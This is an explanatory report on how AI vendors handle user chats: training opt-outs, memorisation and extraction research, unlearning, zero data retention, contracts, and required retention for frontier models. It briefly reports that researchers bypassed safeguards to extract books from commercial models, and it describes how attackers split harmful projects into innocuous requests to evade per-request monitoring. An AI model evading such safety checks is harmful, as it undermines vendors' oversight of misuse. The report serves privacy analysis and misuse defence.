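Anthropic and GitHub both exempted their business customers. They based the exemption on account type, although The AI Downside argues that privacy now depends on how much a customer pays. Anthropic included subscribers to Max, its most expensive personal plan, in the new training choice, while a developer who spent a few dollars on the API kept the old protection. Business customers, unlike most individuals, may have lawyers who read the terms, and may be bound by promises to their own clients that would force them to leave if the vendor started training on their data.

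Anthropic gave the most direct notice of the four, because users eventually had to answer a question to continue. The main complaint was about the question's preset switch. When a vendor only publishes an announcement, people who do not read company blogs may never learn that the default has changed. Zoom's customers took about five months to notice its new terms.

Vendors that changed their training defaults have usually trained only on data from after the change. LinkedIn is the clearest exception. When LinkedIn extended training to Europe in 2025, the Dutch data protection authority warned members that the data could go back as far as 2003. Members who had posted for two decades had written most of it before they could have known anyone would train a language model on it. LinkedIn let them opt out, but only from future training.

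## What does opting out of training achieve?

Opting out of training keeps a person's conversations out of a vendor's future training runs, with some exceptions. It does not change models the vendor has already trained, and outsiders have no dependable way to check that the vendor honors the opt-out.

### How chats become training material

Vendors build language models in two broad steps. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which teaches it grammar and facts about the world. In post-training, the vendor adjusts the model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Chats are most obviously useful in post-training because they show what people ask for and which answers they like, but Anthropic's training notice, as of December 2026, allowed the company to use chats at any stage and to reuse them for newer models.

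According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* (August 2026), a consumer chat can qualify for training in four cases: the user has allowed it, Anthropic's safety systems have flagged the chat, the user has submitted it as feedback, or the user has joined a scheme such as the Trusted Tester Program. Anthropic can also use the user's style settings and any data collected through Claude for Chrome, its browser extension. Neither Anthropic's help pages nor OpenAI's give the share of eligible chats that the company selects, so users who leave training on cannot tell whether a particular chat was used to train a model.

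Before training, Anthropic detaches each chat from the user's ID, such as an email address, and runs software that filters or obscures sensitive details. That software has to catch much more than names. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used a language model to check 1,242,109 user messages for twenty types of personal information and found some in 34.5% of them. Few people stated their age or gender, and most revealed themselves through context, such as their job or where they lived. A filter could remove the patient's name from the clinic manager's letter and still leave in the details of an uncommon operation, the month it took place and the name of a village.

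The vendor can then train the model to imitate the chat, which makes the model more likely to produce similar text. It can also have the model write several answers to the user's question, ask people to judge them, and train the model to favour the answers they preferred. In that case, the model learns mainly from the judgements. The vendor can also use chats that broke its rules to train a classifier to recognise similar ones.

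### One user's timeline

Suppose the clinic manager has a personal Claude account and leaves training on. The manager pastes in the patient's letter in January, and in February Anthropic trains a model on chats that include the letter. The manager opts out in March and deletes every chat in April. The table is based on Anthropic's retention page of July 2026 and its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* (August 2026).

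| Date | What stops | What Anthropic deletes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: the manager chats | Nothing | Nothing | The chat, and possibly a de-identified training copy, for up to five years |
| February: Anthropic trains a model | Nothing | Nothing | The chat's effect on that model |
| March: the manager opts out | Training on new chats, and on the January chat in future runs | Nothing | The stored chat, the February model and any training run already under way |
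| April: the manager deletes everything | Any future training on the deleted chats | The chat history at once, and the stored chats within 30 days | The February model, and any flagged chats or feedback |

The March opt-out had most of the effect on training, because it excluded both the January chat and new chats from future runs. The April deletion mattered more for storage, since a vendor cannot leak or hand over a letter it no longer holds. To keep the letter out of the February model, the manager would have had to opt out before training began.

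Anthropic promises not to train future models on a deleted chat, but it does not state on its retention page whether it also erases the de-identified copy. It has detached that copy from the manager's ID, so it needs another way to find it, and it does not explain how it does this in its help pages.

On ChatGPT, opting out in March would achieve less, because OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations after a user opts out (June 2026). OpenAI could therefore still use the January chat to train a model in, say, early April. Deleting the chat first would help, unless OpenAI had already de-identified it.

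### Feedback and flagged chats

On both services, rating an answer can bring a chat back into training even after the user has opted out. Anthropic does not combine the feedback with the person's other conversations. As of September 2026, Anthropic may also train on material from business accounts that someone reports through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so an employee who clicks one could send a confidential conversation to training without an administrator's agreement.

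Users have less control over flagged chats. Even if they opt out of training, Anthropic may use these chats to train its models for detecting misuse. This is less of a privacy risk than training Claude on them, because a classifier that only returns a score cannot recite the chats it learned from. But Anthropic may also use flagged chats for its safety research, which could include many kinds of work.

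### Why deleting a chat does not remove its effect

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. For each passage, software measures how badly the model predicted the text and adjusts the weights so that the model would do slightly better next time. No single weight holds the patient's letter, and later passages change the same weights again. When Anthropic deletes the letter in April, the weights it computed in February do not change.

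The effect of one letter is usually too slight to notice, but models sometimes memorise a passage, meaning they give that exact text an unusually high probability. Getting a model to reproduce memorised text is called extraction. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences they train on. The range is wide because the estimates come from different models, datasets and methods. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data.

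Anthropic tells users that its models do not store text like a database and cannot consult their training data once trained. This is a fair description of how the models work, but it might lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that the models cannot repeat long passages from that data.

### Experiments on recovering training data

Researchers have extracted training data from language models since at least 2021, and in 2023 a team used simple, repetitive prompts to get an earlier version of ChatGPT to produce some of its training text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a book's opening words, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word.

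Researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1 blocked the first attempts, so the researchers had to get around them. They recovered 10% or less of the text for most of the other books they tried. The experiment shows that safeguards in a commercial product can hide memorised text without removing it.

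Other extraction claims are weaker because a capable model can produce a short phrase by predicting ordinary English. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains that the field normally requires a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. He criticises a paper whose main result was that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after further training. It counted matches of only five words, pooled across 100 attempts per excerpt, and its prompts contained detailed summaries that could have revealed the text. Cooper has co-written several of the main extraction papers, including the one on Harry Potter, so he has no general objection to such findings.

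Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often short matches wrongly suggest memorization. They gave OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of passages from its training data and for about 1.8% of similar passages outside it. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore have been ordinary prediction.

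They also found that a model can memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. For some books, they counted a 50-token passage as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, even if the model's chance of producing it was close to one in a billion billion billion. That chance was far higher than for comparable text the model had not seen, but too low for anyone to get the passage by asking repeatedly.

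Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments closest to chat data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, they looked for post-training data in a model's output. Chat models learn during post-training to recognise a marker that opens the user's turn. The researchers gave OLMo 2 little more than that marker, had it generate a million samples, and compared these with the 939,000 examples from one stage of its post-training. Very few samples matched an example almost word for word. When they compared meaning, using software that scores how similar two texts are, they found at least ten times as many matches.

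They also recovered exact training questions from a model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This is surprising because reinforcement learning does not directly teach a model to repeat its prompts. A model may therefore memorise a user's question even if the chat is used only to collect ratings.

Barbero and colleagues were interested in the commercial value of the data, so they counted a maths problem with different answer choices as a match. Such a match would not reveal what a patient wrote. Their method also requires control over the marker, which commercial services normally do not give users, although the researchers do not rule out a workaround.

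### Do these results apply to users' chats?

None of these experiments tested user chats that a vendor had collected and filtered. Famous books are an easy case for memorisation because copies and quotations appear all over the web. The patient's letter might appear once, without the patient's name, among a huge number of other texts. Anthropic may also remove repeated passages and randomise certain sequences before pre-training, which makes memorisation less likely.

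The post-training results suggest the opposite. Post-training datasets are much smaller than pre-training datasets, and Barbero and colleagues found that a model was more likely to memorise an example if it had already been trained on similar ones.

The chance that a stranger could get a commercial model to recite one ordinary, filtered chat is probably very low. It is higher for text that people paste repeatedly. If a clinic's staff put the same confidential protocol into hundreds of chats on personal accounts, removing the staff's names would still leave hundreds of copies of the protocol. Outsiders cannot quantify either risk without access to the vendor's data.

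### Can a model be made to forget?

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the effect of particular data from a trained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for a strict definition, under which the result should be statistically almost indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch without that data. A vendor could meet this standard by retraining, but that is too expensive to be practical for every deletion request.

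Many methods that take less computation than retraining change the model's answers without making it match a retrained model. Some make it less likely to produce the deleted text, which Yoon and colleagues call suppression. Others teach it to say that it doesn't know, which they regard as training the model to follow a policy. In either case, the model may still hold what it learned. Yoon and colleagues point out that rephrasing a question or asking it in another language often brings back supposedly forgotten material.

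Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested six main unlearning methods on two open models. On one of them, Yi-6B, one method reduced accuracy on the material to be forgotten from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. After brief further training on the same material, accuracy returned to about 77%. This alone is not strong evidence that the knowledge had survived, since the training showed the model the answers again. Better evidence is that training on unrelated data also restored some of the knowledge, though more slowly. The researchers also found that handling many deletion requests in succession could ruin the model's general performance.

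Compression can accidentally undo unlearning. Vendors often store a model's weights with less precision to make it cheaper to run, and unlearning may change the weights so little that rounding them removes the change. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes compression as one of three recovery tests. Newer methods hold up better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, after heavy compression, its method's score for word-for-word memorisation rose from 1.1 to 5.8 on a set of news articles and barely changed on a set of books.

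*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) scored eleven unlearning methods on whether they removed the data, preserved the model's other abilities, hid the fact that a deletion had taken place, and let the vendor demonstrate the deletion. None passed all four tests. The paper's own addition improved the scores, but it has the original model write drafts and rejects those that contain the deleted material. The vendor would still be running a model trained on the data, so this does not meet the strict definition of unlearning.

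*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a more exact method, which replays training without the deleted data. This comes much closer to real deletion, but a vendor would have to plan for it before training begins.

In practice, a deleted chat's effect lasts until the vendor retires the model, unless a regulator orders the vendor to delete the model sooner. The effect might outlast the model, because vendors can train new models on the output of old ones, and Barbero and colleagues showed that this can pass on some of the original training data.

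### Can an outsider check that a vendor honoured an opt-out?

The clinic manager could test the opt-out by turning training off, pasting an invented patient with a long random reference code into several chats, and asking later models to complete the code. The manager would then need to compare the code's score with the scores of other codes generated in the same way but never sent to anyone. This follows the method of Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues. If the planted code scored higher than all 99 unused ones, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 100.

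Commercial chat services generally return text without the probabilities that this comparison needs, so the manager might learn only whether the model completed the code. If it did, that would be strong evidence of training, though the manager would have to rule out the exceptions for feedback and flagged chats. If it did not, the manager would learn very little, because the vendor might have trained on the chat after its filters removed the code, or the model might not have memorised it.

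Membership inference tests use statistics to judge whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The strongest ones train many similar models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to see how well this works. They scored the test by the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5.

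Under realistic training conditions, the scores ranged from 0.55 to just under 0.70. This is better than guessing, but far too weak to support a claim that a vendor trained on one person's chat. Training a model on half the data twice, instead of all of it once, raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74. Earlier studies reported scores of about 0.8 with simpler tests, but many compared older training texts with newer unseen ones, so the tests may have been detecting the age of the text.

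An outsider would do worse than Hayes and colleagues, who knew how the target models had been trained and could build thousands of copies. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) cites a 2024 argument by Zhang and colleagues that these tests cannot prove that a model trained on someone's data. Proof would require showing how the commercial model would have behaved without that data, which nobody can do. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes newer tests that pool weak signals from many records. These might help a publisher with thousands of articles, but they offer little to one person with a few chats.

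An auditor inside the company could do much better by checking the record of users' settings against the lists of chats in each training set, but would depend on the vendor's records being complete. Detaching chats from user IDs also makes the check harder, because the auditor has to search the training set for a person's text instead of their name. Tiwary and colleagues' measure of whether a deletion worked has a similar weakness, since only the vendor has both versions of the model needed to calculate it.

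### What vendors learn without training on chats

A vendor can still study how people use its service after they turn off training. Without reading any text, it can count messages, measure response times and see which features people use. It can also run the chats through a model that outputs only general patterns.

Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study millions of conversations without human reviewers (*Clio*, 2024). Claude notes the general subject of each chat, with instructions to leave out private details. The system groups similar chats, and Claude writes a summary of each group. Clio then discards groups with too few people or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for personal information. Analysts can explore the summaries to see, for example, what people most often ask for help with.

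These safeguards reduce the risk of exposing someone but do not remove it. Claude can fail to leave a detail out of a summary, and may miss it again when it checks its work. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack designed to extract private information from the output of systems like Clio.

Anthropic has also run this kind of analysis for outside researchers. In a 2026 pilot called Anthropic Insights, it analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations each for Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 Claude Code conversations for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All came from personal accounts. For Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only users who had allowed training. It did not state this restriction for the Stanford and Oxford conversations, so those may have included conversations from users who had opted out.

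Opting out of training on ChatGPT also appears to keep a user's messages out of OpenAI's regular statistics on personal use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (October 2026) draws on a sample of messages sent since July 2024. According to the method note for an earlier edition, OpenAI excluded deleted conversations and people who had opted out of training.

OpenAI said that in its 2025 study of ChatGPT use, automated tools sorted users' messages into categories and researchers did not read them. According to a United Nations University summary, the researchers worked in a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. It also warns that the tools could misclassify messages, especially in subtle or multilingual conversations.

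## What does zero data retention guarantee?

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a vendor promises not to store prompts or responses after it finishes a request. The promise covers only certain features of certain accounts, and it has exceptions for misuse and legal duties. The vendor may therefore still store a ZDR customer's uploaded files, program output and flagged conversations.

### From no training to no storage

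The weakest commercial guarantee is the promise not to train on business data by default. It doesn't limit how long the vendor keeps the data or who can read it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (November 2026) include this promise, but customers can waive it by turning on a setting for the Development Partner Program, according to the company's *Service Specific Terms*.

The promise may leave out customers who don't pay. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) ruled out training on content only if it came from "paid Services", a condition the current version no longer has. Developers often test software on a free API tier before paying, so they should check the vendor's terms for unpaid use, Google's for instance, before testing with private data such as a patient's letter.

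The 30-day limit on OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs gives somewhat more protection, and every API customer gets it by default. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it, or if keeping them is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

OpenAI also offers approved customers a control called Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps prompts and responses out of its abuse monitoring logs, except for images and files in rare cases. OpenAI can still store application state, such as the answers that the Responses API saves unless the developer turns storage off. An approved customer who leaves storage on could therefore still have a month of conversations on OpenAI's servers.

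ZDR keeps content out of the logs in the same way and also turns off storage in the Responses API and the older Chat Completions interface. If a developer's software asks OpenAI to store a response there, OpenAI treats the request as if it had asked for no storage. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that the company's staff cannot review ZDR customers' content, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

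### How customers switch it on

OpenAI and Anthropic give ZDR only to customers they approve. OpenAI requires its ZDR customers to make sure their own users follow its policies and to make any reports the law requires.

After approval, a "Data Retention" tab appears in the customer's OpenAI settings. An administrator chooses ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for the whole organisation and can then keep, switch or remove that control for each project. A project set to "None" goes back to ordinary 30-day logs, even if the rest of the organisation has ZDR. Anyone relying on ZDR should therefore check the setting for the project whose API key they use.

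Anthropic turns on ZDR separately for each organisation, and a large company may have several under one account. If a hospital group opens a new organisation for its research department, the new organisation won't have ZDR until the group asks for it. An administrator can also turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace, for example to use a Covered Model, while the other workspaces keep ZDR. As of September 2026, API customers can confirm their retention period in their account's privacy settings, according to Anthropic.

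Anthropic's ZDR arrangement for its API does not cover the chat apps in its Team and Enterprise plans, Claude for Excel, or the playground in the Claude Console, where developers try out prompts. ZDR for Claude Code on an Enterprise plan needs separate approval. Anthropic keeps Enterprise chats indefinitely unless the customer sets a shorter period, according to its *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. If the clinic has ZDR for its own software but an employee pastes the same letter into the clinic's Claude app, Anthropic may keep that copy indefinitely.

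In January 2026, OpenAI listed control over retention as a feature of ChatGPT Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu, but not of ChatGPT Business (OpenAI, 2026).

### Features that need storage

Zero data retention (ZDR) can remove abuse monitoring logs but leaves much of the application state in place. A vendor keeps the logs for its own purposes, so it can agree to do without them, but it cannot run a customer's batch job overnight without storing the batch. These examples from OpenAI show the difference (November 2026).

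| API feature | Abuse monitoring log | Application state | Does ZDR cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 30 days | At least 30 days by default | Yes, with storage turned off |
| Embeddings, which turn text into numbers for searching | 30 days | None | Yes |
| Audio transcription | None | None | Yes |
| Conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted | No |
| Uploaded files | 30 days | Until deleted, or until an expiry date the customer sets | No |
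| Batch jobs | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model using the customer's examples | 30 days | Until deleted | No |

OpenAI's table is easy to misread because it lists "None" as the application state for the Responses API and mentions the 30-day default only in a note further down the page.

ZDR also allows the caching described earlier, including OpenAI's encrypted tensors. Anthropic holds its cache in memory and deletes it promptly after it expires.

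Anthropic's list of features outside ZDR is similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date. When Claude runs a program, Anthropic keeps data from the container, the sealed environment where the program ran, for up to 30 days. It applies the ZDR label strictly enough to exclude message threads, which hold a conversation between requests, even though it keeps them only in encrypted memory and deletes them within an hour of their last use.

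Anthropic does not block ZDR customers from using any of these features. If a developer uses one, Anthropic stores the data under that feature's own rules. Anthropic describes this as the customer's choice to step outside ZDR for that data, but the person choosing may be a programmer who has never seen the agreement.

Healthcare customers get stricter treatment. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a clinic needs a contract called a business associate agreement with any company that handles patient data on its behalf. Once an organisation has signed Anthropic's agreement and turned on the HIPAA setting, the API rejects most requests that use a feature the agreement doesn't cover. The error names the feature, which the developer has to remove before trying again.

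This check produces no error for the browser use tool, which runs on the customer's computers, even though the agreement does not cover it. The error message describes blocked features as unavailable "without Zero Data Retention", so a customer might conclude that ZDR would unlock them, but Anthropic instructs customers to remove the feature. An administrator cannot switch the HIPAA setting off again, so a company that needs the blocked features for other work has to use a separate organisation.

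Under the HIPAA setting, Anthropic can still store patient data, protected by encryption, access controls and audit logs, and it tells healthcare customers that they do not need ZDR as well. But the error helps guard against accidents, and Anthropic could offer ZDR customers the same check, since it already has the software to reject requests by feature.

### A ZDR customer adds three features

Suppose the clinic's own software sends patients' letters to Claude under ZDR and receives draft replies. Each letter is part of the message itself, so Anthropic stores nothing once it has returned the reply, unless one of the exceptions applies.

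On 1 March the clinic's developer uploads a file of past complaints for Claude to consult, turns on code execution so that Claude can count the complaints by month, and uses Anthropic's MCP connector to link Claude to an appointment system run by another company. All three improvements work the first time, and the clinic's ZDR setting does not change.

| Data | Who now holds it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
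| The complaints file | Anthropic | Until the clinic deletes it or it reaches a set expiry date |
| Files and results in the code execution container | Anthropic | Up to 30 days, so until 31 March for data created on 1 March |
| Data that passes through the MCP connector | Anthropic | Its standard policy, normally up to 30 days |
| Requests sent to the appointment system | The other company | That company's own policy |
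| Letters and replies in requests that use none of these features | Nobody | Not stored |

Anthropic is less clear about what happens to a letter in a request that uses code execution. It says customers step outside ZDR for "that specific data", which could mean either the container's contents alone or the whole request. The clinic should assume Anthropic may keep the whole request for up to 30 days, or get a written answer.

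The developer could have built much the same thing within ZDR. ZDR covers PDFs sent inside a message and tools that run on the customer's own computers, so the clinic could send the complaints with each request and do the counting on its own machines. Its software could also query the appointment system and put the result in the prompt. This would take more work and computation, and the appointment company would still see the queries, but Anthropic would not store the results.

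If the clinic had enabled the HIPAA setting, each of the three features would have produced an error instead.

With the same changes on OpenAI's API, OpenAI would keep the file until the clinic deleted it. Data in the container would last until the container expired or the clinic deleted it. The appointment company would again apply its own policy. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) likewise disclaim responsibility for data once it has passed to an outside app that a customer has connected to ChatGPT.

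### Exceptions that apply under ZDR

Vendors still run automated safety checks on ZDR traffic, because software can assess a message while the vendor is processing it. Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged conversations also applies to ZDR traffic, and the company says it keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers. These results are scores, not text, but they mean that the vendor keeps some information about a request.

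Anthropic does not promise, in its API documentation or commercial retention policy, to tell customers when it keeps a flagged conversation, so they may not find out.

OpenAI handles suspected misuse differently. It reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and it promises to notify those customers in writing beforehand. Under this arrangement, which it calls Safety Retention, OpenAI may store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. It does not give a general two-year period for keeping flagged content. The customer's other content keeps its existing protection.

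The exception for images of suspected child sexual abuse applies to every OpenAI arrangement, and US law requires the company to report such material.

The law may also require either vendor to keep data. Anthropic agrees in its commercial terms to notify customers when a court or the law requires it to disclose their data, unless the law forbids the notice.

Whether ZDR applies can also depend on the model. Under Anthropic's contract terms, its right to keep data from Covered Models supersedes any ZDR commitment. However, some eligible customers can temporarily use these models under ZDR, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* (November 2026).

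### Anthropic's standard retention period

Anthropic's documents appeared to conflict on how long it keeps API data without a ZDR agreement, as described earlier. The most likely explanation is in its commercial retention policy, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* (June 2026). Under that policy, Anthropic deletes API prompts and responses within 30 days of receiving or generating them, unless an exception applies.

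*API and data retention* refers readers to that policy for Anthropic's standard rules. Its statement that Anthropic keeps no conversation content by default therefore probably covers only what individual features store on top of the standard period.

As with personal accounts, the commercial policy lets Anthropic keep safety scores on flagged chats for up to seven years and feedback, including bug reports, for five. Anthropic does not exempt ZDR customers from the feedback rule, so their staff should leave confidential text out of bug reports. Anthropic may also anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics and keep it for longer if the contract allows it, which customers can check before signing.

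### The contracts around the guarantee

A data processing agreement sets out how a vendor may handle personal data for a business customer. According to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*, customers automatically accept the company's version when they accept its commercial terms. The *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) allows Anthropic, as processor, to handle personal data only to provide the service and on the customer's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise.

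Under OpenAI's data processing agreement, which took effect in January 2026, the settings a customer chooses can count as instructions, and the customer is responsible for configuring matters such as retention and deletion lawfully (OpenAI, 2025). If a developer uploads a complaints file through OpenAI's API and nobody deletes it, OpenAI can argue that it kept the file because the customer told it to.

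European clinics should read the description of the data at the end of each agreement. Anthropic's lists "None" under special categories of personal data, a legal term that includes health information. OpenAI's says that the parties do not intend to transfer sensitive data, though users might include some unexpectedly. A clinic that plans to send patients' letters every day should ask the vendor to correct this description.

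The agreements also give customers some rights concerning security breaches and new subcontractors. Anthropic promises to report a security breach within 48 hours of becoming aware of it, while OpenAI promises to do so "without undue delay". When a new subcontractor is appointed to handle personal data, customers have 15 days to object with Anthropic and 30 days with OpenAI. If OpenAI cannot resolve the objection, either side may end the affected services, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees for the remaining period.

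A data processing agreement does not replace a business associate agreement. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI prohibits customers from processing patient data covered by HIPAA unless they have signed its healthcare addendum, and warns that it did not design all its services for such data. For example, as of November 2026, the addendum does not cover web searches with live internet access on OpenAI's API. It can cover an offline search mode that uses only cached pages, but only if both the project and its organisation have ZDR.

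Vendors also hire outside auditors to check their security. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* (April 2026) lists SOC 2 Type 2, a standard for auditors' reports on a company's controls, and several international security certifications. Customers can ask OpenAI for its latest audit reports once a year. Anthropic provides its SOC 2 report on request.

An independent auditor can examine a vendor's procedures and issue a good report without testing whether zero data retention requests leave copies behind. A customer who wants assurance that they don't should check the report for such a test.

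Customers may also inspect vendors at their own expense, normally no more than once a year. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its audit reports instead. Few clinics could afford an inspection thorough enough to confirm zero retention, since it would involve searching a vendor's storage systems for data that should not be there.

If a vendor breaks its promise, the customer may not recover much. Anthropic limits its liability for most claims to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes indirect losses. Under that limit, a clinic that spent $300 a month could recover at most $3,600, however much the breach cost it. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has the same 12-month limit, with exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

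Anthropic can also change its standard commercial terms. Changes take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them and are not retroactive. Customers with a negotiated contract should make sure it includes the ZDR commitment and the notice Anthropic must give before changing that commitment.

### Customer-managed keys and data residency

Customer-managed keys protect data that the vendor has to store. With OpenAI's version, Enterprise Key Management, the customer keeps the encryption key in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. OpenAI applies the key to application state, such as the files and batch jobs that ZDR does not cover, so the two controls complement each other. OpenAI also blocks features that are incompatible with customer-managed keys, which it does not do for ZDR. For example, a developer who tries to use the Assistants API in a project with customer-managed keys gets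 an error.

The key cannot hide a prompt from the machine that runs the model, because the model needs readable text. Protecting text at that stage would require confidential computing, which uses protected hardware.

Data residency lets a customer choose the region where the vendor stores its data. OpenAI offers eligible API customers a choice of ten regions, and charges 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026. Customers who choose a region outside the United States also need approval for abuse monitoring controls.

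A provider may store data in a region without running the model there. As of November 2026, OpenAI can store and process data in the United States and Europe and, for a few models, in the United Arab Emirates. It offers only regional storage in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, India, Singapore and South Korea.

Suppose a British clinic has zero data retention and chooses the UK region. If it only sends letters to the Responses API, OpenAI has no conversations to store in the UK, and the model that processes the letters may run in another country. Regional storage matters more for uploaded files and batch jobs. A clinic that mainly cares about where its letters go needs regional processing.

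OpenAI also excludes what it calls system data from its data residency promise. System data includes billing records, usage statistics, the names of people who log in, and the templates developers use to make the model answer in a fixed format. A developer who puts a patient's details in a template could therefore send them outside the chosen region.

### Buying a model through a cloud company

A ZDR agreement with Anthropic does not cover every platform that sells Claude. If a cloud company is the processor, its terms determine what it stores, and the customer has to ask that company for equivalent protection. The table reflects Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026 and excludes Covered Models.

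| Route to Claude | Processor | Zero data retention | Health data agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | On request | From Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | On request | Not available |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Under AWS's terms | Under AWS's terms |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Under Google's terms | Under Google's terms |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | On request | Not listed |
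| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Not listed | From Anthropic, with a setting on the Azure account |

Product names don't reliably show these differences. A US clinic could get ZDR on Claude Platform on AWS but could not use the platform for patient data covered by HIPAA. For that data, it would have to use Anthropic's own API or Microsoft Foundry, or make an agreement with a cloud company that acts as processor.

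Anthropic states that it has no technical access to customers' prompts or responses on Bedrock or Google's managed version, except in connection with Covered Models. According to a copy of AWS's terms kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' legal documents, AWS can still tell a model's developer how a customer uses the model, without including the customer's content. Programs such as Claude Code may add metadata to their requests, and AWS may tell Anthropic which metadata is present.

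Microsoft licenses the models it sells directly under the customer's existing Microsoft agreement, with extra terms for particular models. Claude in Microsoft Foundry works differently. In its contract *Addendum Claude*, the German software company BRYTER tells its customers that Microsoft only provides the technical connection and does not process the content of prompts and answers. Anthropic processes that content, wholly or partly outside the European Union. Customers might otherwise assume from Microsoft's name that their data stays with Microsoft.

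A billing option can change which company receives the data, and therefore whose retention rules apply. ClickHouse, a database company, offers AI features that use models hosted on Amazon Bedrock. According to ClickHouse's *Applicable model developer terms*, if a customer links its Claude account for billing, ClickHouse sends that organisation's Claude requests to Anthropic instead.

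## Why do some frontier models come with required retention?

Some misuse of an AI model is visible only when software compares many requests, which is impossible if the vendor discards each one after answering it. Anthropic gave this reason in June 2026 when it stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models. Customers objected, and by the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both moved to systems in which the customer stores the conversations and automated software checks them.

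### Anthropic's rule of 9 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic designated both as Covered Models, its name for models that are a large step up in ability and could do more harm if misused. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, customers must accept 30 days' storage of prompts and responses on every platform that offers these models.

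Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic was already storing their conversations. The rule affected organisations with ZDR. On Anthropic's API they could turn on retention for a single workspace, but on Microsoft Foundry they needed a separate Azure subscription for the new models. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud platform, the stored data stayed with the cloud company.

Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. If the company's software flags a conversation as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

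TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* described the rule as setting aside earlier zero data retention (ZDR) contracts. That is true only for the new models, since Anthropic kept its ZDR commitments on older ones. But a company that had negotiated ZDR expecting it to cover each new Claude model now had to choose between the best model and those privacy terms.

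### The argument for keeping the data

Vendors' safety checks on ZDR traffic look at each request separately, so an attacker can get past them by dividing a harmful project into small tasks that look harmless. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example from OpenAI in which each request reads like ordinary research but the requests together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

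Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, adds that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. The software needs a record of an early session to compare it with a later one. Anthropic concludes that someone must store the data for a "meaningful period of time", which it set at 30 days.

A rough calculation helps explain why comparing requests matters. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers send a certain kind of request 1.2 times as often as honest users do. One such request is almost no evidence that an account belongs to an attacker. If the requests are independent, though, each one multiplies the odds by 1.2. Thirty raise the odds about 240 times, which still leaves only a 2% chance that the account belongs to an attacker. Fifty raise them about 9,100 times, and the chance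 is then close to one in two. These figures are invented, and real software would need more requests because one person's requests are never fully independent.

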